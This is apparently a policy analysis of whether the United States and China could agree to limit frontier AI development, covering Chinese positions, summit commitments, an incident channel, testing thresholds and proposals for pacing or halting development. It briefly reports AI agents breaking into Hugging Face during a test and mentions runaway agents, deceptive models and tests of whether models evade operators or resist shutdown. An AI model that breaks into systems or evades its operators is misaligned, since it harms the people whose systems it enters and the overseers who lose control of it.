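Existing models can do much of the work that AI Plus requires. If Chinese developers stopped training more capable models, factories and hospitals could keep installing the current ones, and engineers could keep making them cheaper. China's core AI industries were worth 1.2 trillion yuan (about $177 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Xi Calls for Equitable Global AI Governance, Unveils New Cooperation Body* (2026). That is a little under 1 percent of the country's annual output, so most of the economic gain Beijing hopes for has to come from other industries using AI.

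China would give up more if an agreement also restricted open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so negotiators who feared dangerous capabilities would probably want to stop developers from publishing the weights of models above some level of capability. American companies mostly keep their best models closed and would lose little from such a rule. Chinese companies have built their influence abroad by giving models away, and Xinhua reports more than 10 billion downloads. An agreement could therefore set the same training cap for both countries but include a rule on weights that mainly restricts China.

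Limits on computing power would conflict with China's effort to make its own chips. In September 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly banned companies from buying one of Nvidia's chips, and Huawei announced plans for a cluster of more than 520,000 of its own chips. Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* called the announcements mostly marketing before trade talks, because Huawei lacked high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expected the Chinese supplier of this memory to make enough in 2026 for at most 300,000 of Huawei's older chips. China was also asking Washington to relax its controls on the memory.

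If China is short of chips now and expects to have plenty in the 2030s, it would give up little by accepting a temporary cap on computing power. A permanent cap would still limit it in the years when it hopes to be strong. The length of an agreement may therefore matter more to Beijing than how strict it is at first.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Official plans suggest that Beijing cares more about applying AI than about advancing the frontier. The AI Plus initiative promotes adoption, and Xi told a Party leadership meeting in April 2025 that AI development should focus strongly on applications. China's planning agency has also tried to restrain some investment, warning in August 2025 against disorderly competition in AI, though Fortune (2025) interpreted this as an attempt to develop AI more carefully without slowing overall progress.

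Some Chinese companies want superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap that treated AGI as certain and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. The company had already committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years to AI and cloud computing, and Wu promised more. DeepSeek's founder has said his company's aim is AGI. Kimi K3, from the small Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes close to the frontier on some tests.

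The Chinese state helps pay for the country's AI industry. In January 2025 it set up an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. Two months later the planning agency announced another fund that it hopes will raise close to 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for AI and other new technologies. But a fund for chips, robots and young companies is poor evidence of a national project to build superintelligence. Even Alibaba budgets under $18 billion a year, while the largest American companies together spend hundreds of billions.

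The Chinese government seems to be racing to adopt AI and to make chips, while several Chinese companies would build superintelligence if they could. The chip shortage makes it hard to be more certain, since a country that can't train the largest models looks much like one that has decided not to. Beijing could also change its priorities within months if a breakthrough in the United States alarmed it.

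A government that isn't racing gives up little by accepting a limit, but it may also have little reason to want one, depending on why it isn't racing. On Gan's scale, survival with half the control is worth 3. If Beijing thinks superintelligence is remote, it might expect a limit to reduce the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, which is worth 0.03. It would refuse if it expected to lose 0.05 in opportunities by accepting. A badly frightened government that was racing hard might lose ten times as much, 0.5, by stopping, but it would still sign if the limit made disaster 30 points less likely, because that is worth 0.9.

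The first government is only 0.02 short, however, so a small trade concession would be enough. And if American officials wrongly believe that China is in an all-out race for superintelligence, a Chinese promise to stop should be worth far more to them than what Beijing would give up by making it. This could create a zone of possible agreement, provided that Washington also believes China would keep the promise.

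### Would a freeze lock in second place?

Beijing dislikes the idea of a freeze because it fears that China would never be allowed to catch up with the United States, while Washington fears that China would use the time to do so.

China has faced this choice before, with nuclear weapons. It had not yet built a bomb when the 1963 test ban was signed, and it denounced the treaty as a fraud that would protect the monopoly of the countries that had. It tested its first bomb the next year. In 1996 it signed a ban on all nuclear tests, less than two months after the last test it considered necessary. A government that remembers this may want to reach the AI frontier before it discusses limits.

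We can put rough numbers on the objection with Gan's payoffs. Suppose a freeze would leave China with 20 percent of the control over the most powerful AI, while a long race with Chinese-made chips would give it 50 percent. If Beijing sees a 15 percent chance of disaster in a race, the freeze is worth 1.42 to it and the race is worth 1.75, so it refuses the freeze. It would accept if it put the chance of disaster above about 26 percent, or if it expected to win no more than about 40 percent of the control by racing. The objection is therefore weaker the more Beijing fears disaster or expects to lose the race.

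Its strength also depends on what the agreement would freeze. A ban on models more capable than today's best American ones would let China catch up, which might take 7 to 14 months if the Americans stopped and Gan's formula is roughly right. A freeze on total computing power, which Beijing would also call a pause, would keep China behind by preserving an American advantage of roughly 7 to 16 times.

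Recent American proposals have encouraged Beijing to expect the second kind. In his September essay on pacing AI development, Amodei also called for continued controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China". China's commerce ministry accused the United States that month of seeking a monopoly in AI, in reply to American complaints about distillation.

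A Party-controlled newspaper has its own reasons to describe foreigners this way, but the suspicion has a basis, because American officials openly say they use export controls to stay ahead. A Fudan University analysis of chip policy concludes that the debate in Washington is still about keeping American dominance and preventing China from catching up. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that each country wants to make sure the other can't establish a technological chokepoint over it (Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026)).

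If Lee is right, Beijing might judge a limit mainly by whether the United States keeps its chip controls. If the controls stayed, China would stop developing frontier AI and still lack the means to resume on equal terms. If they were lifted, it would at least end the pause with a better supply of chips, which many American officials most want to prevent.

### What have Chinese leaders said about slowing down?

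On 14 September 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the American calls for a slowdown without accepting or rejecting one. In Xinhua's English version of his remarks, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would harm efforts to govern AI, and said that all parties should promote open and inclusive development.

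Guo's Chinese wording is less clear than the English translation, "fear-mongering". The phrase appears in *【ＡＩ】中國外交部：散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), by the Hong Kong financial news service etnet, and means roughly "spreading threat narratives of all kinds". Guo could have meant warnings about AI, about China or both, since Amodei's essay contained both. Etnet's headline writer took him to mean AI. If he meant China, his answer leaves more room for talks about slowing down than the translation suggests.

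Xi had given a fuller statement in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the *Full text* (2026) that Xinhua published, he calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control". In the same paragraph he asks countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, took this as a criticism of American technology controls. Xi also compares AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability, so safety in this picture is a way to keep going quickly.

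Xi also announced the launch of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. When he promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in 2025, he said he hoped it would provide "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, rules and technical standards (Xi (2025), in *Full text*). Twenty-nine countries have signed the founding agreement. Alongside the launch, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places and regional centres for AI applications. None of these tasks involves limiting frontier models, and WAICO gives China a way to gain influence over AI rules without accepting any limit.

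A bilateral deal could even be awkward for Beijing. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry said in June that AI "is not the exclusive preserve of major powers" (China Daily, 2026). If Beijing then agreed with Washington on who may build what, other WAICO members could accuse Beijing of joining the monopoly it complains about.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi spoke about AI differently to different audiences. The *Full text* (2026) of his remarks to Asia-Pacific leaders describes AI as an engine of growth and calls for its broad application, but does not mention limits or loss of control. He told Trump that their countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to a Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He had made much the same request at the White House in September (DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To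 Slow Down AI?*).

Xi has raised human control of AI with Trump at least twice, when he could have kept to trade and Taiwan. But human control can mean anything from testing models before release to stopping their development, and Xi hasn't said publicly which he wants.

### Who would decide, and who would carry it out?

Chinese institutions disagree about AI, though mostly out of public view. Chen's security ministry wants to quickly set up a system to prevent and control AI risks (China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026)). The planning agency wants growth without waste, and the commerce ministry defends Chinese companies against American sanctions. The armed forces want better weapons. Alibaba and its rivals need the government's goodwill to keep building AI, which they want to do.

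Chinese safety researchers are the group most likely to favour limits out of the same worries as their American colleagues. They have formed the China AI Safety & Development Association, a counterpart to the government safety institutes of other countries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants an international halt to superintelligence, has gathered statements by Chinese experts and officials in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In one from 2025, a Chinese AI expert warns of "existential risks" once large models begin to deceive people. The collection can show that the concern exists in China, but not how common it is or whether Xi shares it.

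Even if Xi agreed to a limit, others would have to enforce it. *A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would ban the most powerful models for 20 years and rely on politically independent national regulators to enforce the ban. China has no regulator independent of the Party. An agency there could revoke a company's licence only if the leadership wanted it to, and it might learn to overlook violations by a favoured laboratory.

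Local governments are another weak point. Officials earn promotion through growth and investment, so those in a city with a leading AI company have reason to delay inspections. During the 2013 to 2017 campaign against air pollution, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories. Compliance improved after Beijing bypassed local officials and sent its own inspection teams. Companies could also cheat without officials' help, for example by buying chips on the grey market or by training several smaller models below the legal limit and merging them.

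But central control also makes limits easier to enforce when the leadership wants them enforced. In 2020 Chinese regulators stopped Ant Group's stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. A determined Chinese government could probably shut down a large training project faster than an American president, who might have to fight the company in court. Beijing's problem is persuading Washington that its determination will last, especially once China makes enough chips to need little from abroad.

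### Which terms does Beijing leave open?

| Possible term | Chinese position in December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about serious AI incidents | Accepts | Agreement with the United States in September |
| Keeping human judgment in command | Accepts in principle | Xi's understanding with Trump; Ma's speech |
| Exchanging methods for testing models | Probably open | Xi's call for common technical standards |
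| Similar safety rules in each country | Open if China writes its own | Xi's Shanghai speech; Chen's essay |
| Ban on publishing powerful open weights | Very unlikely | Xi's support for open source |
| Foreign inspectors in data centres | Unlikely, and only if mutual | Chen's fear of foreign data collection |
| Mutual limit that preserves the US lead | Very unlikely | Reaction to Amodei's essay; complaints about chip controls |
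| Equal ceiling that China could grow into | Not excluded | No public answer |
| Global body for AI | Wants one, without power over its own development | WAICO; Xi's support for the United Nations |

Beijing has the least reason to refuse an equal ceiling, but that is one of the limits Washington is least likely to offer. Washington would prefer a freeze at today's shares, which Beijing would reject. Both could still accept terms between the two. Even if Washington expects to win 80 percent of the control and Beijing expects to win 50, under Gan's payoffs and a 15 percent chance of disaster, both could accept a deal that gives China 29 to 42 percent. To move from 20 percent into that range, China would need something in addition to the freeze, such as more chips or a right to build up to an agreed level.

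## What have the two governments agreed so far?

Between May 2024 and November 2026, the United States and China agreed to talk about the risks of AI, to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, and to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. American officials say the two also agreed to involve humans in major military decisions. None of these terms limits the development of frontier AI.

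| Meeting | AI terms | Who has stated them | Cost to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | None beyond the talks | Separate statements | Officials' time |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | Almost nothing |
| Busan, October 2025 | None | – | – |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Start an official dialogue | China's foreign ministry; Bessent | Officials' time |
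| Washington, September 2026 | Continue the dialogue; set up an incident channel | Both governments | Depends on what each must report |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | Bessent | Small if "major" is read narrowly |

### From Geneva to Busan

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to begin official talks on AI. The only round under Biden, held in Geneva in May 2024, produced no joint statement. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that the two sides wanted to discuss different things. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls.

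Singer adds that in 2024 Washington rejected "chips for safety", the idea of relaxing those controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. This is the closest thing in the record to a refused offer, and it suggests that American officials valued the controls more than any safety promise China might make. But we can't infer from it how they would have responded to a mutual limit, which would have slowed both countries' most advanced projects.

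In 2024, each country co-sponsored the other's nonbinding resolution on AI at the United Nations General Assembly. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made this commitment in 2022, together with Britain and France, so only China's agreement was new. Beijing probably gave up very little by agreeing, since a Communist Party so concerned with control does not want software to start a nuclear war.

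*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a China Focus student essay, treats the Lima statement as a starting point for wider cooperation but notes that it was brief and non-binding. Under the statement, either country could still use AI to detect an incoming attack or to advise the leader who decides how to respond, and neither can check the other's launch procedures.

Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce in Busan in October 2025 but announced no AI commitment. China's account of the meeting merely listed AI among several promising areas for cooperation.

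### One dialogue with two names

The talks resumed after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, in particular to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The White House seems to have given this less weight. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* lists 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases among the outcomes, but nothing on AI.

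Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. On 21 September, Bessent said it was "going to be called the U.S.-China AI Dialogue" (Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026)). By the end of the week, the White House was calling it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The White House also announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of AI (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) doesn't mention "super intelligence".

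The two texts are otherwise almost identical, as the quotations in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. In both, the governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents. The White House scheduled the next exchange "by" November, and Beijing "in" November. Since the Trump administration uses SI for AI in general, the different names don't change what the dialogue covers. They could cause trouble later if the two governments tried to ban superintelligence in the stricter sense.

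The leaders' own remarks were further apart. On the day of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. In Xinhua's Chinese account, which Yicai published, Trump told Xi that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. Both could be accurate, because Trump could welcome talks and still refuse limits. Xi said that the two countries should each develop their strengths and not guard against each other, which was probably a complaint about chip controls.

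The United States proposed the incident channel. Bessent described it as an emergency line for AI safety incidents and said he also wanted to discuss runaway AI agents (agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and attacks by non-state actors (Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). Both governments had a recent example from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

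However, Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. The governments had not settled the details when the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

How burdensome the channel would be depends on these details. A duty to warn the other country of an incoming AI-driven attack would be almost no burden, but a duty to report every loss of control inside a domestic laboratory would be a much heavier one, because the reports would embarrass leading companies and could reveal what their unreleased systems can do.

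A channel is also useful only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that a channel's value would depend on who staffs it and how much each government prioritizes it.

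China's commerce ministry says the dialogue belongs to the existing mechanism for trade talks, which He and Bessent also lead (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). The same two officials can therefore discuss tariffs, chips and AI, which should make it easier to link these issues than it was in Geneva. This arrangement also means a trade dispute could stop the AI talks. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, had suggested in May that the governments discuss chips separately to keep a better atmosphere.

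### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

The evidence for the military commitment from Shenzhen is Bessent's account. On 20 November, he told CNBC that the two leaders' agreement requires a human to take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and bars SI from carrying out major military actions by itself. AsiaOne reports that later in the interview he said only that a "major military operation" would not be launched without a human.

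These versions could restrict the two armed forces to very different degrees. American and Chinese warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor may be too slow to react. A rule covering "any" military decision could prohibit this, while a rule covering "major" operations would not. Both armed forces could probably accept the narrower rule without changing much. The Pentagon has had a policy on human judgment over the use of force since 2012.

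Press accounts of the Chinese readout don't include the military commitment. The longest of these, HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, reports that Xi repeated his general appeal for human control of AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* adds that both sides promised more cooperation on AI. The leaders also adopted a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin that day, but its reported subjects were strategic stability, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations, not AI (*Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*).

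Bessent may still be right, since Chinese diplomats have called for human control over weapons before, and a summary of a long meeting leaves things out. But a commitment that only one side has described is weaker than the one from Lima, because the two governments would have no shared text to consult if they later disagreed about what they had agreed to.

Reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" are based on an interview Trump gave NBC the same day. He said that he and Xi both thought it would be positive to have guardrails, at least on a minimal basis. When NBC asked what that meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to a Reuters report carried by HuffPost Greece. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this as an agreement to establish guardrails, but Trump described only a shared opinion,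 and neither leader promised to act on it.

The opinion is still a change from September, when Trump wrote that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the US Department of Justice). Earlier in November, he told CBS he didn't mind guardrails as long as regulation didn't leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). He probably has light guardrails in mind, given his speech in Shenzhen against controlling SI.

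The next session of the dialogue was to follow the summit, and United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. It is unclear whether the session took place or what it produced. Trump and Xi were also due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the trade truce among the issues still to be settled.

### Does the record show a zone for limits?

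When two governments accept the same terms, each has presumably judged that the terms leave it better off. That is good evidence of a zone of possible agreement for a dialogue and an incident channel, though either government could have misjudged its interests.

This reasoning applies only to the package as a whole. The AI terms from September came with a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, so one side could have accepted AI terms it disliked to get the tariff cuts. That is unlikely, because Washington proposed the channel and Xi publicly asked for the dialogue to continue.

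Neither government has accepted any limits on frontier AI, so the evidence doesn't show whether a zone of possible agreement exists on such limits. There may be none, or the two governments may not have looked for one.

Trump's post in September supports the first explanation. If he was right that China also wanted to leave AI where it was, both governments preferred continued development to restraint, which would be a deadlock. But he wrote the post before the meeting, and Beijing has not publicly said the same. Washington's behaviour is better evidence of the American position. It refused to trade chips for safety in 2024 and tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit. Both actions show how much it values its lead, though neither was a response to an offer of mutual restraint.

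The evidence that the governments haven't explored limits is more direct. Trump says he and Xi agreed that guardrails were a good thing but never discussed what they would be. Both governments have described the dialogue's agenda as covering risks, benefits and incidents. In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on the two countries to "jointly discuss globally-applicable rules and standards" (Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Beijing also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Beijing may therefore be saving some of its proposals for a forum where it expects more support.

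The two governments have barely begun negotiating over limits, so the lack of an agreement should hardly change our view of whether a zone for limits exists. Suppose we initially think a zone is as likely as not. If there is no zone, they will certainly have agreed on no limits by now. If there is one, suppose the chance that they would still have agreed on none is 90 percent. The probability that there is no zone then rises only from 50 to 53 percent. If they had negotiated over limits for ten years, that 90 percent might be 30 percent, and the lack of an agreement would raise the probability to 77 percent.

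Hotlines between other rivals have not always been followed by arms limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963. The Soviet premier rejected an American proposal to limit missile defences in 1967, but his government signed a treaty limiting them five years later. India and Pakistan have had a military hotline since 1971 but have never agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals.

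### Can cheap agreements still matter?

A sceptic would object that an agreement shows how much a government cares about a danger only if the government gives something up for it. Gan's payoffs, in which survival with half the control is worth 3, allow a rough calculation. If a government gives up 0.003 for an incident channel, it must expect the channel to reduce the chance of disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. To give up 0.5 for a pause, it would have to expect a reduction of at least about 17 points. A government's support for an incident channel therefore doesn't tell us whether it would accept a pause.

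The objection is right about what the agreements reveal, but the agreements could still affect what the two governments do later, because the zone depends on what each believes about the danger and about the other side. Under Gan's payoffs, two countries that each expect to win 80 percent of the control have no zone if both put the chance of disaster at 15 percent, but a narrow one would open if both raised that estimate to 22 percent. A few serious incidents, reported through the channel and confirmed by experts in both countries, could plausibly raise their estimates that much.

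The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could also bring the two sides' beliefs closer together. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. Officials who distrust each other's warnings may find it harder to dismiss a test that their own researchers can repeat. The forecasters who argued for months and hardly changed their minds had no such test for the long-term risks they disputed.

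China Focus goes further and argues that a notification channel would enforce itself, because both countries are vulnerable to the same accidents. This is too optimistic, because a government whose laboratory loses control of a system may prefer to hide the accident, especially if it thinks it can contain the damage. An honest report would be persuasive precisely because governments have this temptation. If Washington told Beijing about a dangerous failure at an American company before anyone else discovered it, Beijing would have some reason to believe the next warning.

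But more information won't always help. If Washington concluded from incident reports that Chinese laboratories were further behind than it had thought, it would expect to win more from a race and would ask for more in a deal. Both governments could also conclude from reports of minor, easily contained failures that the danger was manageable.

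## Which proposed limits could leave both better off?

The least demanding proposals would probably leave both countries better off, but they would hardly slow frontier AI. A long halt would slow it a great deal, but on present evidence at least one of the governments would rather race. The proposals in between, such as compulsory testing or a slowdown that begins only if a danger appears, are the hardest to judge.

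### Safety measures in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would test and regulate its own AI because it thinks this serves its own security, whatever the other does. Officials and researchers from both sides would meet to exchange warnings and methods, such as ways to test whether a model can design a pathogen or evade its operators.

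Each country has something to teach the other. American researchers have worked on frontier safety for longer, while China has four years' experience of making companies register and test their models. Sheehan thinks the Chinese rules didn't dramatically slow innovation. The meetings would also give each government a better idea of how seriously the other takes the danger. American officials can't simply believe a Chinese assurance, but Sheehan argues that a detailed conversation often shows whether the other side has put serious thought into a risk.

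By sharing safety techniques, each side might strengthen its rival a little, because some of these techniques also make models more capable. Sheehan would accept that risk for a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. He thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now, and he would walk away if Beijing treated safety as something to trade for chips.

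Most of this doesn't depend on a zone of possible agreement, because a government that tests models for its own sake will do so without a deal. But that also means parallel measures leave out precautions that are worth taking only in return for the other country taking them too. For example, a precaution might set back the country that takes it by 0.1 on Gan's scale and make a disaster 2 percentage points less likely for both countries. Those 2 points are worth 0.06 to a country that expects half the control, so it won't take the precaution alone. If both countries take it, each gains 0.12 and loses 0.1, so both end up 0.02 better off.

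### Where do interests coincide?

Mitre (2025), a vice president at RAND, described five problems to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. These problems help to sort the possible subjects for a deal, and the table compares what the two countries would want in each.

| Problem | Shared interest | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden "wonder weapon" | Neither wants to be surprised by one | Each would like to have it first |
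| Shifts in national power | Very little | Each wants the economic and military gains for itself |
| Non-experts able to make weapons of mass destruction | Terrorists could attack either country | Keeping models from them may mean restricting China's open weights |
| AI systems that act as independent agents | Loss of control could harm both | They may disagree about the danger and about who should slow down |
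| Instability during the race | Neither wants a war that starts by mistake | Reassuring a rival can mean revealing secrets |

Unlike a deal about wonder weapons or national power, a deal about terrorists wouldn't have to divide something both countries want, because neither government gains when a terrorist gets a better weapon. Neither gains from loss of control either, but the main way to reduce that risk is to slow development, which again raises the question of which country wins. An editorial comment in a Fudan University publication on a report about AGI strategy also describes a limited but meaningful basis for cooperation between the two countries.

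### Keeping dangerous tools from third parties

Terrorism and crime were among the first subjects Washington suggested. Before the May 2026 summit, Treasury officials said the two leaders would discuss cooperation on threats from non-state actors, according to Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*. Washington later suggested that American and Chinese laboratories could police themselves and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, cites a Reuters report about that proposal and calls self-policing insufficient after the year's incidents.

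Both countries would gain from warning each other about groups using AI to attack hospitals or make a pathogen. The country giving the warning would reveal some intelligence about how it found the group. Cyberattacks are harder to cover in an agreement than biological weapons, because both governments carry out cyberattacks and would want to keep their tools.

A deal to keep the models themselves from people who would misuse them would burden Chinese companies more than American ones. American companies can comply by closing a terrorist's account, while Chinese companies would have to stop publishing the weights of their best models. The two countries could probably agree to share warnings, but they may not be able to agree on rules about weights.

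Shared test methods have a different problem. To find out whether a model can help with cyberattacks, testers give it hacking tasks and score the results. A developer can then train the model to score higher on the same tasks. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) therefore warns that a test of this ability can also help developers create it. It adds that research into how models work internally has sometimes led to more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers who are short of chips.

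*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests asking whether a form of cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. Sharing a test of whether a model obeys an order to shut down seems fairly safe by these standards, but sharing one built on classified knowledge of pathogens doesn't. The two governments could still compare their general approaches to biological testing without exchanging the test questions.

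### Testing duties above a threshold

A testing duty would require developers to check their most powerful models before release. The law would identify these models partly by the number of operations used to train them. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment) in the training data, so a model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data would need about 10²⁶ operations. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish in under two weeks.

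*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that governments are converging on a threshold of about this size. South Korea's rules use roughly 10²⁶ operations as a reference point, and a Chinese standards committee has a special tier for systems near that level. A draft bill in the US House would set a comparable threshold. The article also reports a proposal for an international threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, combined with evidence that a model is far more capable than earlier ones.

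Developers above the threshold would test for four dangers:

- cyberattacks on critical systems
- biological and chemical weapons
- manipulation on a large scale
- AI that its operators can't control

They would also report serious incidents, and GCSP suggests a deadline of about 72 hours.

The loss from such a duty would be modest. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. If only American companies waited 30 days, they would lose about a seventh of their seven-month lead in released models. If Chinese companies waited too, the gap would stay the same. Companies in both countries could keep working on their next models in the meantime.

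A threshold based only on computing power could still seem unfair to Washington. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, one twenty-fifth of the lower end of the band. A Chinese company that uses a few chips efficiently might therefore avoid testing that its American rivals had to undergo. Considering capabilities as well would help, but the two governments can dispute a model's capabilities more easily than a count of operations.

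GCSP is too optimistic about the United States when it treats testing before release as the strongest point of agreement between the major powers. Trump's order is voluntary and explicitly rejects mandatory licensing. But his government has become stricter in practice. The Center for American Progress describes a secret system that amounts to licensing, and reports that the government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks. American officials evidently accept some delay when a model worries them, even though they reject a general legal duty.

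Beijing has less to lose if Chinese agencies do the testing, since its companies already register and test models. Both governments would also need staff who can test models well. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds.

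### Pacing the frontier

Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of frontier AI so that safety work can keep up. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts at pacing, but they didn't say how it would work. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, tried to turn the idea into an agenda for the September 2026 dialogue. It proposed an emergency line, a definition of the threats that would justify slowing down, a working group on pacing, a commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents.

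The two governments have since agreed on an incident channel and further talks, but not on a definition. The definition matters more than the other items because it could let each country promise to slow down only once an agreed kind of danger appeared.

Beijing may have provided the starting point in late August, when a post by the state broadcaster CCTV set out two principles for talks. It said that talks should separate a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and that the United States must first show that any rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met the second demand, because it restricts some American models while exempting Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary testing framework.

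A government risks less by signing a conditional promise than by agreeing to an immediate pause. If it would lose 0.5 on Gan's scale from a slowdown, and it sees a one in five chance that the condition will ever be met, its expected loss is only 0.1. Once the condition was met, the slowdown would still have to cut the chance of disaster by about 17 percentage points to be worthwhile, as an immediate pause would. But a government could find a reduction of that size much easier to believe after a serious incident.

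The two countries might also disagree about whether the condition had been met. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that the choices facing both countries will change as they get closer to AGI. A government that believed it was a few months from winning would have the most reason to deny that anything was wrong.

Pacing could reduce a danger that China has no other way to control. The Center for American Progress suspects that the Party worries less about its own laboratories than about an American one rushing out an uncontrollable model under pressure from investors. If so, Beijing would benefit considerably from an American slowdown, though it would have to slow its own attempt to catch up in return.

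On the American side, Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September, saying "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." If that was his real reason, the United States might accept a mutual pause if it could trust China to join, and so would not be in deadlock. But he may have chosen the reason that was easiest to defend in public, and Trump, speaking later in Shenzhen, opposed any control of SI without mentioning what China would do.

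### A halt before superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted the most detailed treaty for a halt. The halt would last until both countries could develop superintelligence safely, which the researchers think might take decades. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and let companies do smaller ones freely.

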